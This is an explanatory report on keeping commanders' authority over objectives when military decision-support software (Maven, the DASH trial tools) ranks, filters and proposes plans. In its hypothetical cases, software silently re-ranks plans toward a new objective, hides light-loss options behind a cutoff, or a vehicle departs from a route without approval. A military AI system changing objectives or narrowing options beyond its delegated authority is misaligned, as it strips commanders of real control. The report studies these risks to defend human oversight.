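# Human authority over objectives in military decision-support interfaces

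## Commanders' objectives and the software that helps pursue them

A military decision-support system is software that informs or advises a human decision but does not carry it out. Headquarters use these systems to collect reports, show where forces are, and draft and compare plans. A commander using one already has an objective, usually because a superior has ordered it. A stated objective is one that a commander has ordered others to achieve.

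Circumstances change while forces carry out their orders, and a system that gathers reports may hold evidence of a change before the commander knows of it. Designers can have the system report the change and leave the commander to interpret it, or have it propose changing the objective. This choice affects who decides what a force is trying to do. Armies settled much of this question for human subordinates long before they had computers, so this discussion starts with orders.

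### How an objective passes down the chain of command

A commander receives an objective from the level above as a mission, which consists of a task (what the unit must do) and a purpose (why it must do it). For example, a division might give one of its brigades, a force of a few thousand soldiers, the task of holding a river crossing for 48 hours, with the purpose of getting a relief column across. The brigade commander then splits the task among battalions, giving each a purpose that serves the brigade's, and the battalion commanders do the same for their companies.

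The commander's intent is a short statement that accompanies the mission and is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, defines it as an expression of the operation's purpose and the desired end state, which is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. An intent may also name key tasks for the force as a whole, such as controlling certain ground. According to the manual, the purpose in the intent is broader than the "why" in the mission and ties the unit's operation to what the higher commander wants. In the crossing example, the division commander's intent might be to relieve a garrison cut off beyond the river, with an end state in which the garrison has supplies and the division can still fight. That intent could still apply even if the brigade's narrower purpose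 no longer did.

Under this doctrine, commanders write their own intent, keep it to a brief paragraph and, where they can, deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means. The manual quotes Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalling that other people drafted dozens of operation orders in his name and that the intention was the one part he wrote himself. Each intent must also fit within that of the commander two levels up, so the brigade commander at the river needs to know the corps commander's intent as well as the division commander's.

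Rules of engagement, by contrast, are directives on when, where and how forces may use force. They limit means. A rule against firing artillery into a town on the near bank may make the crossing harder to hold, but it does not change the objective. NATO keeps its rules in a Military Committee document, MC 0362/2, which *AJP-3*, the alliance's manual for the conduct of operations, lists among its references.

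Authority to change any of these generally lies with whoever issued it or one of their superiors. For the crossing, the powers are divided as follows.

| Element | In the example | Who may change it | What the brigade commander may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hold the crossing for 48 hours | Division commander | Depart from it when it no longer fits the situation, staying within the intent |
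| Purpose | Let the relief column pass | Division commander | Judge whether the task still serves it |
| Intent and end state | Relieve the garrison; garrison supplied, division able to fight | Division commander, within the corps's intent | Interpret it and act inside its limits |
| Rules of engagement | No artillery fire into the town | The authority that issued them, or a higher one | Tighten them for the brigade, or ask for wider ones |
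| Orders to battalions | Which battalion holds which bank | Brigade commander | Change them |

The entry on the task is unusual because a subordinate cannot cancel a superior's order but may sometimes have to stop following it. This possibility comes from mission command, the Army's approach to command and control, in which commanders tell subordinates what result they want and leave the method to them. The manual traces the approach to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers had noticed that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff.

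Its American example is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and get as far as possible into enemy country. Grant declined to set a campaign plan, but he asked to see Sherman's as early as possible. In his reply, Sherman went beyond the task and said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. From this reply, Grant could see that Sherman understood the purpose of the attack.

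The manual calls the duty to depart from orders disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow the plan until they realize that it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve their commander's intent and report when they can. Doctrine requires this, but the subordinate must consider whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination in the wider operation. A subordinate who has time tries to contact the commander, describes the new situation and recommends a course of action. One who cannot reach the commander, or who would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, must depart from the order. Under the manual, a subordinate who is in doubt should generally act, provided the action stays within the intent.

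The manual's example is Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from the drop zones where they were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the seaborne landing. Small groups attacked nearby enemy positions, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The paratroopers could no longer carry out the planned task, but they still served its purpose by other means.

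Most doctrine on initiative is written for cases like Sicily. The manual's examples of reasons to depart from an order are an unforeseen enemy action, a new or more serious threat, and a golden opportunity. Its general rule also covers a task that remains feasible after its purpose has lapsed, since the order no longer suits the situation, but that case resembles none of the examples. It is probably also harder to notice, because the unit keeps succeeding at its assigned task.

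### What a decision-support system does

Doctrine separates command from control. Command is lawful authority over subordinates, and in the manual's words "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters." Commanders may delegate authority, but they stay responsible for what follows. Most of what decision-support software does falls under control, which includes collecting, processing, displaying and sharing information. The manual describes control as more science than art.

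The software first fuses data from sensors and units. Their reports come in different formats, at different times and with different errors, so the software has to match records that describe the same thing. For example, a drone video, a radioed position and an entry in a supply ledger may all refer to the same truck. The fused records then appear on a display, typically a map, where staff in several headquarters can see the same units and movements.

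Next the system, or a staff working with it, generates courses of action, which are candidate plans for achieving an objective. Software can build these from templates, search through combinations of units, routes and timings, or use a language model to write drafts. Whatever the method, people have to supply the objective and the planning assumptions, which are things planners take as true so that planning can proceed. If one proves false, the plan may fail or no longer serve its purpose. In the brigade's plan, assumption 3 is that the relief column will use this crossing.

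Army staffs ranked plans by hand before they used computers, with a table called a decision matrix. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a guide for staffs, puts the matrix in the fifth step of planning, where the staff compares courses of action. The commander approves one in a separate sixth step, and orders follow in the seventh. In its common form, the matrix is a weighted sum. Suppose a brigade's staff scores two plans for a crossing from 1 to 3, higher being better, on how long the crossing stays open (weight 3), expected losses (weight 2) and ease of leaving afterward (weight 1). Plan A scores 3, 1 and 1, which gives 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Plan B scores 2, 3 and 2, which gives 6 + 6 + 2 = 14, so B ranks first. Planning software can compute the same sum, or a more elaborate one, for thousands of plans, using a formula called its objective function.

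The matrix is based on the assumption that the crossing is worth holding. If that stopped being true, Plan B would still beat Plan A by 14 to 12. A ranking can correctly identify the best way to hold a crossing without showing that the brigade no longer has a reason to hold it.

Once the commander has approved a plan and the staff has issued orders, the system tracks execution. It compares reported positions, supplies and timings with the planned ones and flags differences. A brigade can be on schedule with every part of its plan even though an assumption the plan depends on has failed. The software will detect that only if someone has entered the assumption and linked it to data that would show the failure.

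How far a commander should trust the results depends on the question. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, and finds that the second kind lack accurate models and directly observed data. Predicting how long a column needs to drive 60 kilometers is closer to the first kind. According to CSET, no system can remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do. CSET adds that commanders struggle to get accurate data about both friendly and hostile forces, and that language models can produce wrong information that sounds confident, along with fabricated justifications for it.

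Users also make errors in deciding how much to rely on the software. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an automated output that is at least as reliable as the alternative. A headquarters can approve a bad recommendation in one case and ignore a good one in another. Experimenters have measured both tendencies.

### Systems in use in 2026

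Of the systems in the public record, the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, has spread fastest. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply computer vision to drone footage. It now combines objects detected in drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, and information on logistics and supply chains, according to Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Pentagon wants it at the center of a single operating picture that would replace fragmented command-and-control tools. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems by September, as reported in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

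US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations by region or function, were heavy users of Maven by the spring of 2025. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) describes them using it to share and analyze planning data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, citing remarks by James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal acquisition program. Since October 1 the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorized personnel at every level of the commands its instructions cover.

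NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations in March 2025, six months after outlining the requirement. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre called it the alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), which also describes its use in two large exercises that year. A year after the purchase, it was running at NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and the joint force command in Brunssum, and the command in Norfolk, Virginia, was to start integrating it in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, gave these details in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) and said of the software that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

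Individual allies are choosing different systems. Poland has signed a contract for Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that France built its own AI-powered command system to test in the exercise, and that its army also has a language model for staff officers, called Berthier.

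These accounts cover data gathering and target finding in much more detail than objectives. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper. The figure measures how fast forces acted after someone had decided what the strikes were for. Stanley also conceded that the department is good at tactical uses but not yet at combining its logistics data. That weakness matters here because the event that undermines an objective may well start with a friendly unit's movements or supplies. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase announcement from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, lists planning and "accelerated decision-making" among the system's functions. It does not specify whether the software generates and ranks whole plans, or whether it could ever suggest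 that a commander pursue a different objective.

### The crossing at hour 20

The brigade has held the river crossing for 20 hours when a higher headquarters diverts the relief column to another crossing. No new order has reached the brigade. It can still carry out its task, because it has the troops and supplies to hold for the remaining 28 hours. But the task no longer serves its purpose, because the column will not use this crossing. The division commander's intent still applies, since the garrison still needs relief and the column is heading there by another route.

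The brigade's best course is less clear than it seems. Staying might deny the enemy the crossing or keep a second route open in case the new one fails, while leaving might free the brigade to protect the column. The division may also have plans for the brigade that nobody has entered in any system. The Army manual lists crossing a water obstacle among the operations that may need tight central control, so leaving without warning could wreck arrangements that other units depend on. With 28 hours left and a working radio, the brigade's commander would normally ask the division first.

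The brigade's decision-support system has received the column's new route. Its designers could have built it to show this:

> The column has been diverted; assumption 3 no longer holds.

Or they could have built it to show this:

> Recommend giving up the crossing and moving north.

The message about assumption 3 is an environmental-change display, which shows what has changed and which part of the plan is affected, without recommending what the commander should do. The recommendation to move north could come from the same data, but it is an objective-change proposal, which explicitly suggests that the commander alter, drop, replace or reorder an objective.

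With the display, the commander still has to work out that the purpose has lapsed and what follows from that, perhaps under fire and short of sleep. The proposal saves the commander that work, but it includes a judgment about what the brigade should now be doing. A commander who accepts it with one click has formally approved a new course but may still lack effective authority, which requires understanding the proposal and having a real alternative to it.

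A human subordinate with enough time would send both messages, because the manual asks for the new situation and a recommended course of action together. But the commander knows that subordinate, and can question them and hold them to account. Which of the two screens should the commander see when the recommendation comes from software?

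## What it means to keep authority over an objective

If the brigade commander accepts the recommendation to give up the crossing, the headquarters log will record an approval with a name and a time. It may not record whether the commander knew that the column had gone elsewhere, had a workable way to stay, or was entitled to make the decision.

### Three conditions

A commander has effective authority over an objective when:

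- the objective that the force is pursuing is the stated one;
- it changes only by a recorded act of someone entitled to change it;
- that person saw what the decision turned on and could have decided otherwise.

Other units plan around a force's stated objective, so it matters that the force is pursuing that one. Suppose the brigade was told to hold the riverbank but has gradually turned to hunting enemy artillery in the hills. That may be sensible, but the division has sent a column toward the river expecting the bank to be held. The stated objective includes the purpose and intent as well as the task, so the brigade can change its methods and still be pursuing it. The best evidence of what a force is pursuing is what it plans to give up when it cannot achieve everything. If the brigade plans to leave the bank whenever it has a chance to attack the artillery, its actual objective is to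 destroy artillery, even if the plan is titled differently.

Changing an objective requires an entitled person because objectives nest. The brigade's task is part of a division plan that the brigade commander sees only in part, and someone who cannot see the rest of a plan is badly placed to remove a piece of it. People who were absent, such as the next shift, need the record to know that the objective changed and whom to ask about it. The record can be made afterward, as when a subordinate who has lost contact departs from an order and reports later. Because logging takes time, the condition covers only changes of objective, not changes of method.

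The demand for understanding and a real alternative rests on an idea from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In this theory, real authority depends on who has the information. Overload and urgency, both common in a combat headquarters, also affect how much real authority subordinates hold. Giving a subordinate more of it encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. Armies that practice mission command accept this trade-off deliberately, with people they have trained, but a headquarters that lets software select the information its commander receives may make the same trade-off without noticing.

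A decision "turned on" the facts that would have changed it if they had been different. At the crossing, these include the column's new route, the chance that the enemy will block it, and whether another unit still needs the bridge, but not every report in the system. The commander could have decided otherwise only if there was another workable option and enough time to consider it. A commander who first sees a proposal 30 seconds before the last moment to move can refuse it only formally. Most real cases fall between that and a full choice, so effective authority comes in degrees.

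### Control of force, a human in the loop, and responsibility

A commander can control every use of force and still lack authority over the objective. At hour 30, the brigade commander might approve each artillery mission at the crossing, knowing exactly what is at the target, without knowing that the column went elsewhere. Conversely, an automatic air-defense battery may shoot down rockets over the bridge without a human deciding on each shot, while the brigade's objective stays as the division set it.

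A "human in the loop" is a person with some part in an automated process. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) point out that a person can be nominally in the loop while an outside supplier determines which options are available. They say people must be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow and to see which model, data and rules shaped it, both of which bear directly on effective authority. Wei and Shu are concerned with commercial suppliers, and their argument is conceptual, without experiments. Their point about options would apply equally if military personnel wrote the filter that determines which ones are available.

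A person can also be legally responsible for a decision without having had authority over it. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, describe a car that hands control to its driver in the middle of a difficult traffic situation. The driver is blamed for a design fault despite having had neither the time nor the awareness to intervene. A commander can end up in the same position. A court or inquiry may be right to hold the commander responsible, but its finding would not show that the commander chose the objective.

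### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Diplomats, lawyers and engineers have argued for years over "meaningful human control", a standard that grew out of concern about autonomous weapons. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the U.S. Army's research laboratory, trace it to two premises. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not exercising acceptable control.

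The second premise applies as easily to objectives as to weapons, and Madison and colleagues extend the standard to command software. They worry that people will end up supervising AI outputs they do not understand and cannot usefully interrupt. Van Diggelen and colleagues go further and define meaningful human control as people making every moral decision. They count any decision that affects human values as moral, which would surely include giving up a crossing that a garrison depends on.

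Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the standard of meaningful human control. They find four elements common to its definitions: a trained and informed operator, a means of intervening with time to use it, a predictable and reliable system, and a framework for accountability. They object that an enemy can jam the link the operator needs, and that waiting for a person sacrifices the speed that made autonomy attractive. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate under mission command. The commander would state the purpose, the result and the limits, and the machine would work out how to achieve the result. Accountability would then come from the training, certification and doctrine of the whole unit, and depend less on whether one individual could have overridden the machine.

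A fictional evacuation illustrates this. A wounded soldier needs surgery, aircraft cannot reach the unit, and the commander sends the soldier in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander picks a partly covered route, ranks concealment above speed, and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle cannot get its message through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

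This is unobjectionable as a change of method, because the objective of getting the soldier to a surgeon never changed and the commander had already decided that concealment mattered more than speed. But the approval came when the vehicle was already on the detour and turning back would have taken even longer. Such late approval would be much weaker protection if the software had changed the destination or the person to be saved.

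Hepworth and colleagues also allow a machine to break its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. Each part has its own objective, which a person may never have stated.

| | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command | Effective authority over an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide | Uses of force or, for van Diggelen and colleagues, every moral decision | The purpose, the result and the limits | What the force is to achieve, and any change to it |
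| What a machine may settle | How to carry out decisions people have made | How to reach the result, including some departures from limits when out of contact | Anything that leaves the stated objective as it is |
| Main safeguard | Awareness, time and a means to intervene | Clear intent, certification, reports back | Recorded changes by an entitled person with a real choice |
| Typical failure | Someone approves without understanding | The machine misapplies the intent | The force drifts toward another aim while everyone follows procedure |

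Meaningful human command fits objectives better than meaningful human control does, because it reserves the "what" and the "why" for the commander. Meaningful human control better explains what the commander must know, and how much time a decision needs, for approval to be meaningful. A headquarters could adopt either concept and still have no rule for detecting a change in its objective.

### Hard cases

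Suppose the brigade's software recommends moving 5 percent of the troops off the bank to deal with an enemy battery in the hills. Over the next day it recommends nine more moves of the same size. The commander approves all ten, and half the brigade is now in the hills. The commander had the authority to approve each move, and all of them are in the log, but nobody decided to give up the crossing to deal with the battery.

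The brigade is therefore no longer pursuing its stated objective, although no single approval was improper. Under a rule requiring a review of any change above 10 percent, no move would have triggered a review if the software compared each plan with the one before it, but the third move would have done so if the software compared each plan with the original. The same problem could arise in the evacuation story. If the vehicle's 5 percent limit applied afresh to each updated estimate, ten successive detours of 4 percent would add 48 percent to the journey without triggering a message.

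Human staffs drift in this way too. Software makes drift easier, because it can recommend small adjustments all day at almost no cost.

A commander may understand a proposal fully and still lack the authority to accept it. The task of holding the crossing belongs to the division. If the brigade commander accepts the proposal to move north and the software then rewrites the supply and artillery plans to match, the objective has changed in practice without a decision by anyone entitled to change it. Accepting the proposal should instead send a request to the division. The request needs to include the facts as well as the recommendation, since the brigade knows the state of the riverbank and the division knows where the column is. A division commander who received only the recommendation would know too little to decide well.

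A subordinate who abandons the task to serve its purpose still satisfies the conditions, because doctrine entitles the subordinate to depart from the order and requires a report of the departure. The U.S. Army's earlier manual *ADRP 6-0* (2012) describes the German tradition behind such initiative, which bound officers to do what the situation required "as they personally saw it." Officers were also personally to blame if they got it wrong.

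Decision-support software can do something similar to marching away from a river. On receiving the column's new route, it could start ranking every plan by how well it protects the column, without notifying anyone that the basis of the ranking had changed. Hepworth and colleagues would allow machines a bounded form of initiative. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" on whether disciplined initiative applies to machines, and they revise his answer to a qualified yes. They rely largely on the evacuation story, which they wrote themselves and which can illustrate the idea but cannot test it.

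Van Diggelen and colleagues offer a more useful distinction, based on how much a system has to interpret. A guided torpedo that hits its target is carrying out a decision that people made when they launched it, whereas an uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralize whatever it classifies as a threat has to interpret much more.

Orders about objectives vary in the same way. "Hold until the column crosses or the division diverts it, then prepare plans for a move north" requires the software only to detect an event, while "Hold as long as holding helps the garrison" requires it to work out what helps. Software may switch to planning for a new objective when someone with the authority to do so has specified both the trigger and the replacement, and its users can see the switch. Otherwise, it should report the change in circumstances or propose a new objective. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge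 that people writing instructions in advance have more time to think but know less about the situation in which the instructions will apply.

In the last case, nobody changes the instructions. The division's end state requires both a supplied garrison and a division that can still fight. Suppose the brigade's software generates 40 plans and discards any with less than a 90 percent estimated chance of keeping the crossing open for the full 48 hours. The 12 remaining plans all involve heavy losses. The plans with light losses, which pull most of the troops back at night, scored between 80 and 85 percent. The commander studies the 12 carefully and picks the one with the lowest expected losses. The filter has almost removed keeping the division able to fight from the brigade's objectives, and the commander, who chose freely from everything on the screen, has no reason to suspect it.

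### How a list of options can shift an objective

Under time pressure, ranking plans has much the same effect as the filter in that example, which removed plans outright. The lower-ranked plans are still available, but someone who reads only the top five of 40 does not see the other 35. If the headquarters adopts the top plan each time, its actions will come to follow the software's objective function, even if no message ever proposes a new objective.

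Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, place this effect at the advisory stage of automation, where people still make every decision but software ranks the options. They argue that early intelligence and surveillance systems narrowed what people saw as their options before any human review, but they give no measurements. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, similarly object that designers build political choices into systems where commanders cannot see them. The 90 percent cutoff is a small example, because it sets how many casualties a better chance of holding the bridge is worth.

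Eli Talbert, a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist, names this problem in *The Triage Trap* (2026). Talbert writes mainly about targets, but most of the argument also applies to objectives. It starts from the premise that AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander before the commander compares any. Talbert's clearest evidence comes from a training exercise in which software monitored hotel cameras. A role-player in a simple disguise left by a side exit, and the software ranked that camera's feed below others with stronger matches. An analyst found the person only after another sensor suggested a departure and the analyst rewound the footage. Talbert offers this single anecdote as an illustration, but it shows that an option can drop out of view without a malfunction.

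The next premise is that commanders cannot weigh options they never see. This applies most to someone looking at a single highlighted building with minutes of fuel left. It applies less to an experienced officer planning a river crossing, who has some idea of which plans ought to exist and can ask why none involves pulling back at night. Talbert then argues that existing doctrine does not help, because it governs who may decide and how they delegate but assumes they can see the options. The filter at the crossing supports this argument, since the brigade could follow every rule on delegation and still lose one of its two objectives.

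Talbert also distinguishes the trap from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives. Training people to be skeptical may help with automation bias, but skepticism about the plans on a screen will not reveal one that is missing. In the best-known precedent, Patriot missile crews in 2003 trusted automated classifications over conflicting human observations, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. Talbert concedes that those crews had the contrary evidence in front of them, so the case shows the pressure of tempo and procedure but not the trap.

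Talbert's remaining premise is that organizations that reward speed will let the narrowing happen, because deliberation looks like delay. Talbert cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, spent little time reviewing each proposed target, but calls those reports politically contested and says the argument does not depend on them.

Talbert concludes that doctrine must specify where systems have to show competing hypotheses, alternatives or uncertainty, even when this takes longer. Three further safeguards would apply once the options are on the screen. One person should find a target and another authorize the strike. Analysts should record their own judgment before they see the software's confidence score. Whoever authorizes the strike should give a one-sentence reason. Talbert admits that these measures take people and time, that some would be impractical in missile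 defense, and that crews may come to follow them by rote. The measures also cannot restore an option the software has already filtered out.

Requiring a one-sentence reason may work better for objectives than for targets. An officer who had to write down at hour 20 why the brigade was holding the crossing would write something like "so that the column can pass", and might then check where the column was.

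### The DASH trials

The U.S. Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) have shown how many options software can now produce. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, use them in simulated combat.

DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who gave each solution ten seconds would need almost 17 hours to review one tool's output. People could not look at every solution in the time available,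 so the software chose which ones they saw. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes battle managers choosing from ranked lists, often with reasons attached. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said the tools could rank their recommendations according to the commander's intent and the evolving situation.

Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes for human staff, but that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The official release was more favorable, rating the software about as accurate as people, but this is compatible with Claude's account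 because human plans also contain errors. The release added that one correction to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

At DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and software tools each generated whole courses of action for problems such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

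The comparison is between the best machine and people in general, in conditions that suited the machine. Ohlund explained the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use it. Generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

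Even with those allowances, the result favors the software. If one or two of the three plans a staff offers would fail, the commander does not have much of a choice either. Better plans, delivered sooner, give the commander more time and more workable alternatives.

The trials measured whether plans were viable, meaning that they could work, but not whether they were still worth carrying out. In DASH 3, people and software received the commander's intent beforehand in a briefing package of about 20 pages. The published results include no case in which the purpose lapsed partway through. They also do not show which options the tools ranked low or left out, whether the battle managers noticed, or whether a commander would have ranked the plans in the same order. A tool could score 97 percent for viability while omitting every plan that served one of two objectives.

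Later trials have only partly addressed these questions. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in sequence, so that one identified what was happening, another matched forces to it and a third generated plans. An omission early in such a chain would carry through to the plans. In July the organizers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which tests whether people and tools can adapt to new limits on means. Ohlund said future trials would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Organizers could easily add a direct test of authority over objectives by diverting the relief column halfway through a run and recording who notices and what they do.

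### Human staffs shape objectives too

A skeptic might say that none of this is peculiar to software, because commanders have always relied on staffs to decide which reports matter and which plans are worth showing. Madison and colleagues describe that reliance as heavy and, given the volume of information, crucial. An operations officer who dislikes a plan can leave it out of the briefing, and the general may never hear of it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says a good staff officer prepares the information and packages the options for the general, and wants computers to do that work and produce a better "menu of decisions." If a general keeps authority when a staff officer prepares the options, it is not obvious why having software prepare them would undermine it.

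The usual reply is that staff officers are answerable inside the chain of command. The general can ask the major what else the staff considered, and can replace a major who hides things. Madison and colleagues describe briefings in which subordinates restate the mission and intent in their own words and then explain their plans in detail, so the commander can catch a misunderstanding before it matters. A software supplier is outside the chain of command, but Wei and Shu list ways it can affect military decisions without giving an order, such as updating a model so that its recommendations change, or threatening to withdraw it.

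This reply is strong for deliberate changes of objective, because someone has to take responsibility for such a change, explain it and accept the consequences, and a program cannot. It is weaker for omissions. The general cannot see a plan that a major left out any more than one that a filter removed, and the major's accountability makes no difference until somebody asks. Software may do better, because it can keep all 300 candidates and its reason for rejecting each one, whereas a tired staff will have forgotten most of what it discarded. The headquarters could also make a named officer accountable for the filter, which would bring much of the selection back within the chain of command.

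Software would still differ from a human staff in two ways. First, a staff officer notices things outside the assigned job. An officer who was planning how to hold the crossing and heard on the radio that the column had turned north would almost certainly mention it, while software will connect the two only if someone has linked the column's route to the plan. Second, one staff's blind spot affects only one headquarters, and a neighboring staff may well see what it missed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that shared AI architectures remove this variety, and with it the chance that somebody will notice what the common model misses. If the brigade and the division rank their plans with the same software and the same cutoff, the division is likely to miss the same plans as the brigade.

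## Setting the objective that the software uses

The division commander's intent did not include the 90 percent cutoff that hid the plans with light losses. A programmer or staff officer had to turn the intent into something software could calculate, and entered that number. Whoever does this work decides part of what the force will pursue, and may not think of it as a command decision.

### From words to a formula

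Designers of planning software begin by choosing quantities they can measure. For drones searching an area, these might be the share of the area they cover and the share of known targets they keep in view. The designers put the quantities on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1, and weight each one, as a staff does in a decision matrix. They may also add limits, which rule out any plan that breaks them, however well it scores.

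Suppose plan A covers 90 percent of the area but tracks only 30 percent of the targets. Plan B covers 40 percent of the area and tracks 80 percent of the targets, and plan C covers and tracks 65 percent. With a weight of 1.0 on area and 0.05 on tracking, plan A scores 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.915. The same formula gives the other scores.

| Weight on area | Weight on tracking | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Ranked first |
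|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.915 | 0.44 | 0.6825 | A |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.345 | 0.82 | 0.6825 | B |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | C |

The plans are the same in every row, and only the weights change. Plan C, the balanced one, ranks first only when both quantities have full weight, so a person who could mark only one priority at a time would never see it ranked first.

Weights also determine how much of one goal the software will give up for another. With weights of 1.0 for area and 0.05 for tracking, one extra percentage point of area outweighs any loss of tracking smaller than 20 points. An officer who told a staff "area first, then tracking" would probably be surprised by this trade-off. Designers can limit it by setting a minimum for tracking. If they require every plan to track at least half the targets, plan A is ruled out and plan C ranks first under the same weights.

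The scale also matters, and it is easier to overlook. If someone doubles the size of the search area and none of the three plans covers any of the new ground, the area scores halve. With equal weights, plan A now totals 0.75, plan B 1.0 and plan C 0.975, so plan B moves from joint last to first even though the weights have not changed.

### What the formula leaves out

None of the three quantities in the staff's matrix for the river crossing refers to the relief column. The staff could try to fix this by replacing the hours the crossing stays open with the tonnage of supplies that crosses the bridge. But at hour 20 every plan would then score zero on supplies, so the ranking would depend only on expected losses and ease of leaving. The ranking would start to favor withdrawal, even though the software had never proposed it.

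An end state also describes a condition that is good enough, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding more of everything. Once the garrison has food for a month, further truckloads would still raise a plan's score and could justify further casualties. Designers can cap the quantity, but someone has to choose the cap. The software also needs a number for "able to fight". A battalion commander unsure what the phrase meant could ask the general, but a programmer might settle on 70 percent of vehicles in working order when the general was thinking mainly of the bridging engineers.

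A formula can also score only the kinds of action its designers modeled. Software that scored the paratroopers in Sicily on forming a buffer at their drop zones would have given them no credit for roadblocks they set up elsewhere.

Nobody has written a formula that ranks every possible outcome as the commander would, although a long enough one could in principle. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reviews earlier projects that explain why. Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the U.S. Air Force's satellite control network, argued that people's evaluations are probably not linear and that some of the information behind them never reaches the software. Hanson and colleagues watched people schedule drones with an algorithm's help and found that these people thought more about overall goals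 and tactical objectives than about numbers. The formula will therefore be incomplete, and the practical issue is who may correct it and when.

### Letting operators change the priorities

Clare and colleagues tested one answer by letting the person supervising the vehicles change the weights during the mission. Their 30 participants were students and researchers with an average age of 21, and only one had any military service. Each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles. Two aircraft and a boat searched for targets, and a third aircraft was armed. Software proposed schedules, which the participants accepted, rejected or modified. Only the human could identify a target or approve a weapon launch.

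The software could score a schedule on five quantities: area covered, search tasks that the operator had created, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed, and fuel saved. Ten participants had a fixed formula, ten could choose one quantity at a time as the top priority, and ten could tick any combination. Chosen quantities had a weight of 1.0, and the rest had a weight of 0.05. The experimenters allowed only on and off settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, an effect called anchoring.

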